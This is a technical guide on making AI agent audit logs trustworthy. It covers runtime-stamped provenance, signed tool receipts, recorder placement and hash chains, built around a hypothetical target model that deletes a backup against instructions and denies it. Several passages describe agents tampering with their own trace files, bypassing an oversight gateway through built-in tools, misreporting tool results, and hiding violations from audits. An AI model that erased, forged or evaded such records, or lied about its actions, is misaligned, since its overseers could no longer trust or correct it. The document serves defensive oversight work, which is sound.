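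More entries from the same log add less evidence than independent entries would, because someone who can forge one entry can usually forge two that agree. Two independent entries at 5 to 1 would together give about 25 to 1.

A better auditor would not help much either. If the auditor never missed a true event and never filed a false finding, a would be 1 and b would be 0, and the formula would reduce to

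L = 1 / f

With f at 0.2, even this perfect auditor's finding would provide evidence of only 5 to 1. To make the entry stronger evidence, the firm has to make forgery less likely.

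## How the runtime stamps identity, session and time

The simplest way to make forgery less likely is to have the runtime stamp the author, session and time, so that the auditor cannot set them. Tool call 38 in session 4471, which filed the disputed finding, can serve as an example.

### One call to record_finding

With each request to the auditor, the runtime sends a schema that describes the arguments of record_finding. The schema contains only content fields:

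```json
{
  "name": "record_finding",
  "description": "Record one finding about the target.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "finding":  {"type": "string"},
      "severity": {"type": "integer"},
      "messages": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "integer"}}
    },
    "required": ["finding", "severity", "messages"]
  }
}
```

The auditor decides to file the finding and emits a call. Suppose it has also seen the number 4472 in one of the target's replies and adds it as a session number. Unless the provider enforces the schema strictly, nothing prevents this. The runtime receives:

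```json
{
  "id": "call_a91f",
  "name": "record_finding",
  "input": {
    "finding": "The target deleted the March backup against instructions and then denied it",
    "severity": 7,
    "messages": [14, 17],
    "session": 4472
  }
}
```

The runtime notes when the reply arrived, parses the call and handles it roughly as follows:

```
CONTENT_FIELDS = {finding, severity, messages}

handle_call(call, reply, session, event_time):
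    number  = session.next_call_number()
    content = the fields of call.input named in CONTENT_FIELDS
    claimed = every other field of call.input, shortened if very long
    problem = check(content, session)      # types, range, messages exist

    provenance = {
        author:           session.role_that_made(reply),
        author_model:     {requested: reply.request.model, returned: reply.model},
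        target_model:     session.target_model,
        session:          session.id,
        run:              session.run,
        tool_call:        number,
        provider_call_id: call.id,
        event_time:       event_time
    }

    with the log locked:
        sequence = log.last_sequence + 1
        provenance.recorded_time = clock.now()
        log.append(sequence, provenance, content, claimed, problem)

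    return problem or {entry: sequence}
```

The log then contains this entry:

```json
{
  "sequence": 2107,
  "provenance": {
    "author": "auditor",
    "author_model": {"requested": "auditor-model", "returned": "auditor-model-2026-06"},
    "target_model": {"requested": "target-model", "returned": "target-model-2026-07"},
    "session": 4471,
    "run": 1,
    "tool_call": 38,
    "provider_call_id": "call_a91f",
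    "event_time": "2026-08-19T14:02:11.200Z",
    "recorded_time": "2026-08-19T14:02:11.230Z"
  },
  "content": {
    "finding": "The target deleted the March backup against instructions and then denied it",
    "severity": 7,
    "messages": [14, 17]
  },
  "claimed": {"session": 4472},
  "problem": null
}
```

The recorder keeps the auditor's session number only as a claimed value. Rejecting any call with an unknown field would be simpler and would keep stray text out of the log. But the auditor would then have to file the finding again, and an investigator would lose a clue, since a session number that the auditor had no reason to write may have come from planted text. If the firm keeps claimed values, it should limit their length and leave them out of the log's search index, so that a search for session 4472 doesn't return a finding from session 4471.

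The runtime numbers the call before checking it, so a call with a severity of 70 still gets an entry, which gives the reason for the failure under "problem". This avoids gaps like those in SWE-agent's records. The sequence number counts entries across the whole log, and the lock prevents two calls that arrive together from getting the same one. The tool call number counts only the calls in session 4471.

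The auditor gets back only the number 2107. It can cite that number to correct the finding later, and the correction becomes a new entry. It doesn't need the rest of the record, and it could copy a date or session number from its context into the wrong place. If the auditor needs the date for its work, a tool can supply it, but the recorder should still read the clock itself. Spring, a Java framework, gives an example of such a tool, which takes no arguments and returns the current date and time.

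### Credentials and connections

The author field should come from a credential that the recorder can check. The process that runs the auditor presents a secret token or certificate when it connects, and the recorder looks up which agent the credential belongs to. The credential stays out of the auditor's context, so the auditor can't reveal it or swap it for another. A single program that runs the auditor and writes the log can skip this step, because it has a record of the role it assigned to the request it just made.

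The recorder creates the session number, 4471, when the auditor's process connects, and attaches it to everything that arrives on that connection. OpenClaw's session flaw arose because the server accepted a session key from the caller instead.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that applies similar rules to human users. It sits between the agent and its tools, on a machine the agent has no credentials for. Each user has a secret key and uses it to attach a message authentication code to every message. The code covers the user and session identifiers, a hash of the message, a random number and the time. The gateway accepts the message if the code matches, the time is within 300 seconds of its own and the random number is new. Requiring a new random number stops anyone from replaying a captured message. The first accepted message ties the session to that user. Every later tool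 call must cite the most recent accepted message, and the gateway takes the user's identity from that message. The runtime has its own token, which never identifies a user.

Kodathala compared this design with others on nine documented incidents involving autonomous agents. The gateway blocked all nine, while a set of rules that checked each call's arguments but not who made the call blocked four. The test was small and run by the system's own designer, but it is some evidence that a text's claim about its author can do real damage if nothing outside the model checks it.

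### Mass assignment, the same fault in web software

A similar problem in web development is called mass assignment. Many web frameworks can copy every field of an incoming request into an internal object, so the developer doesn't have to write code for each one. This becomes a vulnerability when the object has fields that the client should not set.

OWASP's *API6:2019* (2019), from a non-profit that publishes security guidance, gives the example of a ride-sharing service. A user who edits a profile normally sends a name and an age, but the service's replies also include a field called credit_balance. An attacker adds that field to the next request with the value 99999 and gets credit without paying. OWASP's examples of sensitive fields include the time an article was created, which only the application should set, and logs also have a creation time field.

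MITRE's *CWE-915* defines mass assignment as a failure to control which attributes of an object an outside input can modify. Its list of real cases includes an application for using language models, in which this fault let someone change a sensitive variable. Snyk, a security company, describes how a GitHub user in 2012 exploited the form for updating public keys to add a key to another organisation. F5's *Mitigating OWASP API Security Risk* notes that OWASP has since merged mass assignment into a broader category, Broken Object Property Level Authorization.

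A recorder that copies all of the auditor's arguments into the entry has this fault, and the same remedy applies. MITRE prefers a list of permitted fields to a list of forbidden ones, and CONTENT_FIELDS in the pseudocode lists the permitted fields. A recorder that only forbids "session" may still accept "session_id" or "sessionId". The recorder also has to check the type of each permitted field, or the auditor could put an object with its own author and time inside "finding".

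If the recorder puts everything into one flat object, the order in which it copies the fields matters. When it writes the stamp first and the auditor's arguments second, the auditor's 4472 replaces the stamped 4471. Storing provenance, content and claimed values in separate objects avoids this.

An auditor may add a session number simply because it would fit in the record, so a recorder should be designed to handle extra fields even when nobody is attacking. An attacker on the web, by contrast, has to find out the field names and usually wants something from the server.

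### Hidden values in current agent frameworks

Most agent frameworks have a way to give tools values that the model can't see. LangChain's *How to pass run time values to tools* shows this with a tool that saves a user's favourite pets. The tool's full schema has two fields, pets and user_id, but the schema given to the model has only pets. When a user says they like cats and parrots, the model's call contains those two animals, and ordinary code adds the user ID 123 before the tool runs. LangChain warns that letting the model control the user ID "may lead to a security risk".

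That guide covers an older version. LangChain's *Tools* documents the current one, in which a developer adds a parameter named "runtime" to the tool. LangChain leaves this parameter out of the schema it gives the model and fills it in when the tool runs. The tool can then read the attempt number and identifiers for the conversation, the run and the tool call. On LangChain's own server, it can also read the authenticated user.

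Other frameworks work similarly. OpenAI's *Context management* describes an object that can hold a username or user ID, and the Agents SDK does not send this object to the model. Tools can also use a version of the object that adds an identifier for the current call. Google's Agent Development Kit creates a context object when a request starts and passes it to the tools as a parameter. Temporal, whose software runs long tasks across several machines, confirms that the kit leaves that parameter out of the schema for the model. Vercel's *Pass state to AI SDK tools and agents with context* describes a shared runtime context, which the SDK keeps out of the prompt, and separate values for each tool.

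A value can come from the model even when it is absent from the schema. LangChain distinguishes state, which tools can change during a conversation, from context, which the program sets at the start of a run and which then stays the same. In one LangChain example, a tool takes a name from the model and stores it in the state as the user's name. That is fine for a chatbot that greets people, but a recorder that read the author from the state would stamp a value the model had written. The recorder should take the author from the context or the authenticated user. In another example in the same documentation, the model supplies the user_id that a tool uses to look up a person's details. A developer who copies that example gives the model the control that LangChain's older guide warned against.

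OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the data programs emit about their own operation, has names for most of these fields. The names in the table come from its *Gen AI*, and the project has since moved them to a separate repository.

| Field in the example | OpenTelemetry name | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Author | gen_ai.agent.id | Provenance |
| Model requested | gen_ai.request.model | Provenance |
| Model returned | gen_ai.response.model | Provenance |
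| Session | gen_ai.conversation.id | Provenance |
| Provider's identifier for the call | gen_ai.tool.call.id | Provenance |
| Severity | gen_ai.evaluation.score.value | Content |
| Finding | gen_ai.evaluation.explanation | Content |

In the sample values, the requested model is gpt-4 and the response model is gpt-4-0613, a particular version, so a recorder should keep both names. The tool call's identifier doesn't show how many calls came before it, so the recorder also needs its own count.

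Programs usually fill in the standard fields themselves, but a standard name does not guarantee that they did. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sets the conversation identifier, the requested model and the tool name itself. But OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* only recommends that software fill in the conversation identifier when it is readily available, so some traces will lack one.

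### Two times and one order

The entry for the finding has two times. The event time is when the auditor's reply reached the runtime, and the recording time is when the recorder wrote the entry. They are 30 milliseconds apart here, but the gap grows if the recorder has a backlog or the network fails. A long gap can also reveal that an entry was added late. For example, an entry with an event time of 19 August and a recording time of 1 October, just after the engineer's complaint, would need an explanation. The time of the alleged deletion belongs in the entry for message 14.

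Both times come from the machine's clock, which the machine regularly checks against a time server and corrects when it has drifted. Suppose the clock was running two seconds fast when the auditor listed the backup folder in call 37 and found no March file. The machine then set the clock back two seconds before the auditor filed the finding in call 38, 1.2 seconds after call 37.

| | Call 37: folder listing | Call 38: finding |
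|---|---|---|
| True time | 14:02:10.0 | 14:02:11.2 |
| Clock reading | 14:02:12.0 | 14:02:11.2 |
| Sequence number | 2106 | 2107 |
| Seconds since the machine started | 8,412.0 | 8,413.2 |

If someone sorts the log by clock reading, the finding appears 0.8 seconds before the check that supports it, so the engineer could argue that the auditor accused the target before looking. The sequence numbers give the right order. The last row comes from a monotonic clock, a counter that never runs backwards, and also gives the right interval, 1.2 seconds. But this counter restarts with the machine, and its readings can't be compared across machines, so the recorder needs the ordinary clock as well.

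If the clock had been two seconds slow, the correction would have moved it forward. The order would have been right, but the interval would have looked like 3.2 seconds.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft logging format, forbids any timestamp earlier than the one before it in the same session. This rule catches crude backdating, but the honest pair above would also fail, and the draft treats a failed check as a critical integrity error. Even with a perfect clock, the check could fail if two tools ran at once and the recorder received the earlier event second, because the draft's only timestamp is the time of the event.

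A recorder can avoid these false alarms by requiring only the sequence number to rise, and by logging every clock correction with the old and new readings. The operator can also have the machine correct small errors gradually, by running the clock slightly slow until it is right. Repeating 14:02:12.0 for call 38 would also pass Sharif's check, but the logged time would be 0.8 seconds wrong.

### Sub-agents, shared accounts and resumed sessions

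An auditor may start a sub-agent, a second model that does part of the work, and let it file findings. The record should name both models, so that readers can tell which one submitted the text and which one assigned the task, along with the person who started the run. The runtime can supply all of this, since it started the sub-agent in response to a particular tool call. It can give the sub-agent its own identifier and credential, and store the number of that call. Sharif's format has a separate record type for delegation, which contains the receiving agent's identifier and a hash of the task description.

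The sub-agent's permission to act is separate from its identity. In Kodathala's gateway, a tool call succeeds only for a limited time after the user's last verified message. This stops an agent from acting indefinitely on an old instruction, but a sub-agent that works overnight could lose its permission halfway through. A firm with long tasks would have to extend the limit or have someone confirm the task periodically.

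Credentials help less when several agents share one. If the testing firm runs twelve auditors on one account, an outside service that checks the credential can establish only that one of the twelve made a call. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine criticizes shared service accounts and borrowed user tokens for the same reason, and recommends a unique identity and a named owner for each agent. Until the firm sets these up, a recorder that receives only the shared credential should name the account and mark the agent as unknown. If the runtime recorded which auditor made the call, it can add that auditor's identity, though the outside service can't confirm it.

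Session 4471 might stop on Wednesday evening and continue on Thursday with a newer model or a different employee in charge. LangChain keeps the same identifier for a conversation, while the program supplies the context separately for each run. A recorder can likewise keep the number 4471, raise the run number to 2 and read the user and model versions again. If the runtime restored those values with the saved conversation, Thursday's entries would carry Wednesday's model version. The recorder has to get the next sequence number from the log, because a restored counter could issue the same number twice.

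Kodathala's gateway limits each session to the user who sent its first verified message, so a second employee would have to open a new session and link it to the old one.

Temporal's software takes a snapshot of the context before it schedules a tool, which may run later on a different machine. The identity in the snapshot is still valid when the tool runs, but the recorder has to read the clock again. If the tool fails and the runtime retries it, an attempt number shows that the two entries belong to the same call.

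### Misconfigured runtimes

Stamping also fails if the runtime doesn't supply the values. In *ToolRuntime error*, a post on LangChain's forum, vivaperon describes a tool that never received its hidden runtime value. LangChain reported the field as missing and added "Please fix the error and try again." Another user reported that a newer version worked. LangChain was right to stop the call, but it put the message in a tool result. A model would normally read that result and might try to provide the missing value, even though it can't see the field. If the recorder accepted that value, the configuration fault would lead to a false stamp.

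*How to pass runtime to dynamically bind tools?* explains that developers who write their own code for running tools have to insert the runtime values themselves. This step is easy to forget. Strict checks can also reject the runtime's own fields. This happened in LangChain with tools that forbid unknown fields, because LangChain checked the hidden values together with the model's arguments. CodSpeed, a service that measures software performance, reproduces a proposed fix that sets the hidden values aside, checks the model's arguments and then puts the hidden values back.

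Sometimes the runtime has no value to stamp. LangChain's information about the authenticated user, for example, is empty when a tool runs outside LangChain's server, as it often does during development. If the recorder filled the gap with a default such as "auditor", every test run would produce entries that look genuine. The recorder should mark the value as missing and never substitute a claimed one. The operator should then stop the session until someone has found out why the value is missing.

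The firm can check for such faults before each run by sending a test call with a false author, session and time and reading the entry. The false values should appear only under "claimed". But this test would not reveal ways to bypass the recorder. When Kodathala left two agent runtimes' built-in shell, file and web tools switched on, the model used those for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. An auditor that can write directly to the log file could bypass the recorder in the same way.

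### Who composed the text, and whether it is true

If everything works, the stamp shows that the process running the auditor submitted this finding in session 4471 at 14:02:11. The stamp would be the same if the auditor had copied the text from the target's reply, a file or another model's finding, or if an employee had typed it into the auditor's prompt and asked the auditor to file it. The firm could compare the finding with everything in the auditor's context, which would reveal an exact copy but could miss a paraphrase.

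The finding may also be wrong, for instance because the auditor misread message 17. Kodathala acknowledges a similar limit. The gateway can't prevent text from deceiving a model, and if the deceived model does something the current user has permission to do, the identity check passes.

In the formula for the weight of an entry, stamping lowers f, the probability of forgery, because text in the conversation can no longer affect the author field. Anyone who controls the runtime can still alter that field. Stamping does not change b, the probability that the auditor files a finding about something that never happened.

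## Where the recorder sits and who holds the signing key

Who can still falsify a stamped entry depends on where the recorder runs and who can use its signing key.

Suppose the testing firm repeats its test with real tools instead of invented ones, and the target deletes the March backup from an online storage service. Software in five places could record the deletion.

| Place | What it can record | What it misses | Who can alter the record | If it can't write an entry |
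|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library in the agent's process | Calls to the functions a developer has wrapped | Functions nobody wrapped, and other programs the agent starts | The operator, other code in the process, and an agent that can write to the file | The agent usually carries on |
| Runtime | Every model reply and tool call it handles | What a command does once it has started | The operator, and anyone who takes over the runtime | The runtime can refuse to run the tool |
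| Gateway between agent and tools | Every request sent through it, and the decision or reply | Tools the agent reaches by another route | The gateway's operator | The gateway can refuse the request |
| Operating system | Files changed, programs started, network connections opened | Which tool call caused an event, and the contents of encrypted traffic | The machine's administrator | The machine carries on or halts, depending on its settings |
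| Receiving service | Requests that reach it, and what it did about them | Everything the agent does elsewhere | The service | The service can carry on, but a receipt is missing |

### Recorders on the agent's machine

A library is the quickest of these to install. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (2026) describes a Python package by Brian Kuan that takes one line of code to add to an agent. The package writes a line to a file for each tool call, model call, data access and approval. It stores hashes and redacted summaries instead of the arguments, but the redaction looks for common formats and could miss a secret in an unusual one. The lines form a hash chain, but whoever holds the file can delete a day's entries and recompute the chain.

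A recorder in the runtime covers more, including the calls that the runtime rejects. Its weak point is usually where it stores the log. *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces* (Qin, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which agents altered their own trace files when they had write access. The runtime should therefore store its log under an account the agent's tools can't use, or send each entry to another machine immediately.

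The runtime also may not record everything a command does after it starts. If the target runs a script, the runtime records the command and its output, but not necessarily each file the script deletes. The operating system can record those deletions whichever program makes them. It is less useful for the March backup, which is on someone else's server. The local operating system would record a connection to the storage service, but the request to delete the file would be encrypted.

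*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes Jing Zhang's proposal to record agents' actions in the kernel, the core of the operating system, on the owner's hardware. This suits someone who runs an agent on a personal computer, but it does not help a customer whose agent runs on a company's servers, because the company controls the kernel.

### Recorders on other machines

A gateway can keep its log on a machine where the agent has no account. But the gateway records only the calls that go through it, so the agents in Kodathala's tests could avoid it by using their built-in tools. Kodathala offers three remedies. The weakest is a script that checks the runtime's configuration for such tools. A stronger one puts the agent on a network where the gateway is the only way out. The strongest keeps the passwords for outside services on the gateway, which adds them to a request only after approving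 it. The agent could then still try to contact a service directly, but the service would reject the request.

A recorder can also sit between the runtime and the model. Qin and colleagues propose a server there that records every request and response before forwarding it. The log is append-only, and the server stops forwarding if a write fails. The log would still contain the target's request to delete the backup even if an intruder had taken over the runtime's machine. The server can't verify the tool results that the runtime reports to the model, and it doesn't record calls to local models or other providers.

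The model's provider can already keep such a record. But some customers have agreements under which the provider retains no data, and the logs providers now offer can omit parts of an exchange or truncate entries.

Stopping the agent when a log write fails keeps the log complete but interrupts the work. The interruption matters little to the testing firm, which can run the session again. It could matter much more if an agent is halfway through moving a customer's files, so the operator might prefer to let it finish the current step and record the gap.

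### Receipts signed by the runtime

Even a well-placed recorder doesn't prevent a model from misreporting what its tools returned. A model working as an auditor might write that it listed the backup folder and found it empty, when it never made that call or the folder held three files. A program can check such claims against a receipt, which is a signed statement that a tool ran with particular inputs and returned particular outputs.

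*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the runtime signs the receipts and the model never holds the key. After running a tool, the runtime stores a receipt and gives the model the output and the receipt's number. The model labels each claim in its answer as direct tool output, an inference, information from an outside source, a statement that nothing was found, or a claim without evidence. It cites the receipt for claims based on a tool. A program then looks up the receipt, checks the signature and compares the claim with the recorded result.

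The signature is a message authentication code over five values:

signature = HMAC(k, id | tool name | H(input) | H(output) | time)

HMAC is a standard way to build such a code from a hash function, and k is the runtime's secret key. The receipt also contains a count of results and a list of facts taken from the output, such as names and prices. Basu writes that changing the count would invalidate the signature, but the printed formula includes neither the count nor the facts, so someone who could edit stored receipts could change the count from 3 to 0 and the signature would still be valid. A checker with the original output could verify its hash and recount the results, but signing every field would be simpler.

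To test the system, Basu constructed 1,800 scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. In 1,200 of them, Basu inserted an error into a correct answer, for example by changing "3 emails" to "5 emails". There were six kinds of error, with 200 scenarios each. The other 600 scenarios had no errors.

| Inserted error | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Reference to a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
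| Claim that a tool found nothing when it found something | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact, such as a different sender's name | 89.1% |
| Wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as direct tool output | 82.3% |
| Citation of a web page the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The checks took less than 15 milliseconds per answer and raised false alarms on 4% of correct answers. The best alternative in the test, a classifier that looks for signs of error in the answer itself, detected 68% and raised false alarms on 10%. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates in the table average only 87%, and the two figures should match because the six kinds were equally common.

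The test used inserted errors, and Basu acknowledges that real ones may be subtler. Real errors are probably also rarer, since two thirds of the test answers contained one. If 10 in 1,000 answers had an error, the system would catch about 9 and raise about 40 false alarms, so roughly four in five warnings would be wrong.

The receipts protect a user from a model that invents or misstates tool results. They do not protect against a tool that returns false data, since the runtime would sign that data like any other. They also do not protect the engineer from the testing firm, which holds k and could sign a receipt for a call that never happened.

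Basu compares receipts with zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a certain model produced a certain output without anyone rerunning the model. According to Basu, the proofs take minutes per query and would not catch the errors in the table, because a model can run exactly as designed and still produce a false sentence. However, they can expose a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, which Basu's receipts can't do.

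### Receipts tied to a decision

Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, describes receipts for the decision to allow or block a tool call. The system works with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which call a small program known as a hook before running a tool and wait for its answer. The hook converts the request into a standard form, checks it against a policy and writes the decision to disk, together with hashes of the policy and the request. It gives permission only after writing this entry, and it blocks the call if it can't write the entry.

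The system can later issue a receipt signed with a private key. It copies the hashes from the stored entry instead of computing them from the current policy file. If somebody loosened the policy on Thursday, a receipt for Wednesday's deletion would still refer to Wednesday's policy.

Zhou also tested whether checking the signature would expose a false receipt. Zhou signed receipts that contradicted the log entries they cited, using a key made for the experiment. The checking program accepted five of these, each with a wrong decision, tool, reason, rule or time. It rejected all five after Zhou added code to compare those fields with the log entry. The engineer would need to make the same comparison.

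Information can also be lost before anything is signed. The hook for Codex joined the parts of a command with spaces, so two different commands could produce the same record. For example, deleting one file named "March backup" would look the same as deleting two files, "March" and "backup". Zhou demonstrated this with constructed inputs and a harmless printing command, but did not show that it happens in normal use. No later check can recover the difference, so a recorder should store the parts of a command as a list.

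A logging wrapper around the hook caused another fault. It held back the hook's output until the hook had finished, but Codex had already stopped reading by then, which broke its handling of denials. Passing the output on immediately fixed this. An operator who adds a recorder to a working system should therefore check that blocked actions are still blocked.

The policy check and the disk writes added a median of 85 milliseconds to each call on Zhou's test machine. The hook already took about 143 milliseconds without a policy, mostly to start up, so the total was about 230 milliseconds. Issuing a receipt took 184 milliseconds and checking one took 174. These delays would hardly matter to an agent that makes a call every few seconds, but they would noticeably slow one that makes hundreds of quick calls.

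An outsider can use these receipts to detect a changed record or a substituted policy, but cannot forge a receipt. This holds only if the runtime obeys the hook and nobody has taken over the machine or the key. The receipts show only that the target had permission to delete the backup, not that the deletion happened.

### A signer on a separate machine

Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, runs on its own machine, so an intruder on the agent's machine can't change the policy or past log entries. The gateway also identifies the user behind a call, whereas a hook like Zhou's has to get the user's identity from the runtime.

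Kodathala reports at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision, which is too short to include a trip across a network. Zhou's 85 milliseconds include waiting for the disk, so the two figures are not comparable.

The gateway also gives users a QR code as a receipt, which they can forward as a picture. It contains a value computed from the user, the message number and a hash of the message, so it shows who sent an instruction but not what a tool returned. Across eight kinds of handling, including compression, screenshots and cropping, an average of 94% of the QR codes still verified. An ordinary signature over the image file failed as soon as anything changed the file. None of the 25 QR codes that Kodathala made with a wrong key passed.

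The gateway holds the shared keys used for both the messages and the QR codes, so its operator could forge either, as Kodathala acknowledges. If the testing firm runs the gateway, the engineer still has to trust the firm. Kodathala recommends private-key signatures for anyone who needs proof that the operator could not have forged, but if the gateway held those private keys too, the operator could still forge the signatures.

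### Receipts signed by the receiving service

The storage service is not a party to the dispute between the engineer and the firm, and it can record directly whether it deleted the backup. Figuera proposes a protocol called Sello, in which services like this one sign the receipts.

The agent's request comes with an access token, a signed piece of data that lets the agent use the service. In Sello, the token also contains the public encryption key of the agent's owner. After carrying out a request, such as deleting a file, the service writes a receipt that records the type of action, hashes of the request and the reply, the outcome and the time. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs the encrypted receipt with its own private key and posts it to a public log. The owner can later find the receipt by searching the log for a hash of the token.

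Putting the encryption key inside the signed token stops an intruder from swapping in a different key. The encryption makes a public log possible, although anyone can still see which service signed a receipt and which receipts belong to the same token.

This design protects the owner even if someone else controls both the agent and the machine it runs on. It would also help the engineer, because the firm can't forge the storage service's signature. However, she would need the firm to decrypt the receipt, and a service that cooperated with the firm could still sign a false receipt. If the target deleted a local copy without contacting any service, there would be no receipt.

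Creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop, and checking one took 0.28 milliseconds, so an owner could check 100,000 receipts in about half a minute. These figures exclude the time needed to post a receipt to the public log, because the test used a local stand-in. The service can post receipts in the background so that a slow log doesn't delay the agent, but if the log fails, the deletion may be left without a receipt.

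The largest obstacle is that services, such as storage providers, have little reason to sign receipts for somebody else's agent. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. Companies that sell agents have a stronger motive to keep checkable logs. Kuan told Help Net Security that they adopt his package "because it closes deals", since customers ask what an agent did with their data.

In a comparison with seven other systems, Figuera credits none of them with having the receiving service sign. This seems too strict for Signet, one of the seven, because Figuera also describes a version of Signet in which the tool's server signs its replies with its own key.

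| System | Who signs | Whom it protects against | Whom it does not protect against | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Receipts | The runtime, with a shared key | A model that misreports its tools | The operator, or a tool that returns false data | Under 15 ms per answer |
| CATP | A program on the agent's machine, with a private key | Someone who later changes a record or policy, without the key | Whoever controls the machine or the key | 85 ms per call, 184 ms to issue a receipt, 174 ms to check it |
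| aiAuthZ | A gateway on another machine, with shared keys | An intruder on the agent's machine, or one user posing as another | The gateway's operator | At most 0.03 ms per decision |
| Notarized Agents | The receiving service, with a private key | The agent and its operator | A dishonest service | 0.45 ms to create a receipt, 0.28 ms to check it, without posting |

A firm could combine these, for example by using runtime receipts to catch an auditor's mistakes during the session and asking the storage service for a signed receipt whenever the target deletes something.

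### Keeping the key safe

If an agent has a command line and its account can read the key file, it can print the key into the model's context, so initially keeping the key out of the context is not enough. The signing program should at least run under a separate account, and preferably on a separate machine. The operator can also keep the key in a hardware device that signs on request and never releases the key. This prevents theft of the key, but the device will still sign a false entry if a compromised runtime sends one.

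Anyone who checks a signature also needs to know whose key made it. A forger can create a new pair of keys, sign a false receipt and enclose the matching public key, and the signature will verify. Zhou therefore requires the checker to get the public key separately from the receipt. The testing firm could send its public key to the developer before the tests start, when neither side knows which findings they will dispute.

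Someone who steals a signing key can backdate receipts. Suppose a thief copies the storage service's key on 1 September and the service announces the theft on 5 September. The thief can sign a receipt on 6 September and date it 19 August, and a rule that accepts all receipts dated before the announcement would accept it. Figuera's rule rejects it because the rule uses the time the public log received the receipt, which the thief can't backdate. A false receipt that the thief posted to the log on 3 September would still pass, which is a reason to announce a theft quickly.

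Rejecting every receipt signed with the stolen key would protect better against forgery, but the owner would lose all the genuine ones. Similarly, a service that replaces its key as a routine precaution has to keep the old public key available, or nobody can check the older receipts.

### When audits deter

A protected log might also affect how an agent behaves. Joshua Gans and Richard Holden examine this in an economic model from October 2026, which Market Business News summarises in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*. In the model, a provider sets an agent's objective and decides when to inspect its actions. The agent can do as authorised, or break the rules and spend effort hiding it.

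In the model, occasional random audits can deter every type of agent as long as evidence of a violation survives attempts to hide it, the agent doesn't find out beforehand whether an audit is coming, and the provider can set a large enough penalty.

A simplified calculation, which is not the paper's own, shows why the evidence matters so much. Let g be what the agent gains from a violation, q the chance of an audit, s the chance that the evidence survives until then, and P the penalty. Breaking the rules pays if

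g > q × s × P

With a gain of 1, an audit in 5% of sessions and a 90% chance that the evidence survives, a penalty above about 22 removes the incentive. If the evidence survives only 1% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 2,000, and if it never survives, no penalty is large enough.

If the agent can erase all the evidence at a loss of c, it keeps g − c whatever the penalty. When c is less than g, a larger penalty therefore won't deter the violation. Erasing also saves the agent an expected penalty of q × s × P, which grows with more frequent audits or heavier penalties. This fits Gans and Holden's finding that stricter audits deter some agents but lead the remaining violators to hide more. So a provider that finds fewer violations after tightening its audits can't be sure that fewer are happening.

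Moving the log to a machine the agent can't reach raises c, possibly so much that the agent can no longer erase the evidence. Gans and Holden also discuss reducing what an agent gains from a violation. An agent that gets credit only for finishing a task may gain more from cheating than from stopping when the task turns out to be impossible. Giving it some credit for reporting the problem reduces the advantage of cheating.

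*Blindfold* (2026), a paper on keeping audit choices secret from agents, also cites the result that random oversight deters an agent only if it can't learn before acting whether it will be audited. If the testing firm switched the recorder on only for sessions it meant to audit, an agent that noticed the recorder would know it was going to be audited. The firm can avoid this by recording every session and deciding afterwards which ones to read.

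Gans and Holden's theoretical model describes agents that weigh gains against penalties, and they did not test it on deployed systems. A language model may break a rule because of a misunderstanding or planted text, and a penalty would then have little effect. The firm would still need the log to find out what happened.

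## Making later changes visible: hash chains, hash trees and outside witnesses

Wherever the recorder is, someone has to store the log, and in the example the testing firm does. Suppose the engineer suspects that the auditor filed a severity of 3 and that somebody at the firm later raised it to 7. Cryptography can help a later check reveal such an edit, but it can't prevent one.

### Linking each entry to the one before

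A separate hash for each entry doesn't protect the log as a whole. Someone could delete an entry along with its hash, or swap two entries, and every remaining entry would still match its own hash. A hash chain prevents this by including the previous hash in each new one:

h(n) = H(h(n−1) ‖ entry n)

The sign ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and h(0) is a fixed starting value, such as a row of zeros. For the third entry, the formula expands to

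h(3) = H(H(H(h(0) ‖ entry 1) ‖ entry 2) ‖ entry 3)

so h(3) depends on the contents and the order of all three entries. The technique is decades old. IETF's *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), a draft internet specification, lists several other drafts that already apply it to the records of AI agents.

The recorder and the checking program have to hash exactly the same bytes. This is difficult with JSON because {"severity": 7, "session": 4471} and {"session":4471,"severity":7} hold the same data but have different hashes. An unaltered log could fail the check if the checker's software orders the fields differently. Kodathala's gateway uses a fixed form of JSON with sorted field names and no spaces. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder for agents that uses a strict version of the binary format CBOR, with rules that also fix how to write numbers.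 A simpler option is to hash each line exactly as stored, but this fails if the firm later moves the log into a database that reformats the lines.

The table shows a log with four entries. Its hashes are invented and have four characters each, while SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters. Somebody changed the severity in entry 2 from 3 to 7 after the recorder wrote the log.

| Entry | Contents as written | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
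|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The auditor lists the backup folder | 5c1e | 5c1e |
| 2 | The auditor files a finding with severity 3 | a47b | 71f0 |
| 3 | The auditor asks the target another question | 09d2 | c6a9 |
| 4 | The session ends | e83f | 3b58 |

A checker who recomputes the chain from the start finds that entry 1 matches and entry 2 does not. Entries 3 and 4 fail too, although nobody changed them, because their hashes depend on entry 2. The first mismatch shows which entry was the earliest to be changed, but not what it used to contain or who changed it.

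If the editor replaced a47b with 71f0, entry 2 would pass, but the check would then fail at entry 3, because the recorder computed 09d2 from a47b. To hide the change, the editor would have to replace every hash from entry 2 to the end.

### Cutting the end and rewriting the whole log

The chain doesn't prevent the editor from doing that, because H uses no secret. Anyone who can write to the file can recompute the values in the last column, and the log will pass. Bindschaedler and colleagues' prototype takes about 48 microseconds to record an entry, and at that speed someone could rewrite a million entries in under a minute. In this example, the altered log would end in 3b58 instead of e83f, and only someone who had noted e83f beforehand could notice the change.

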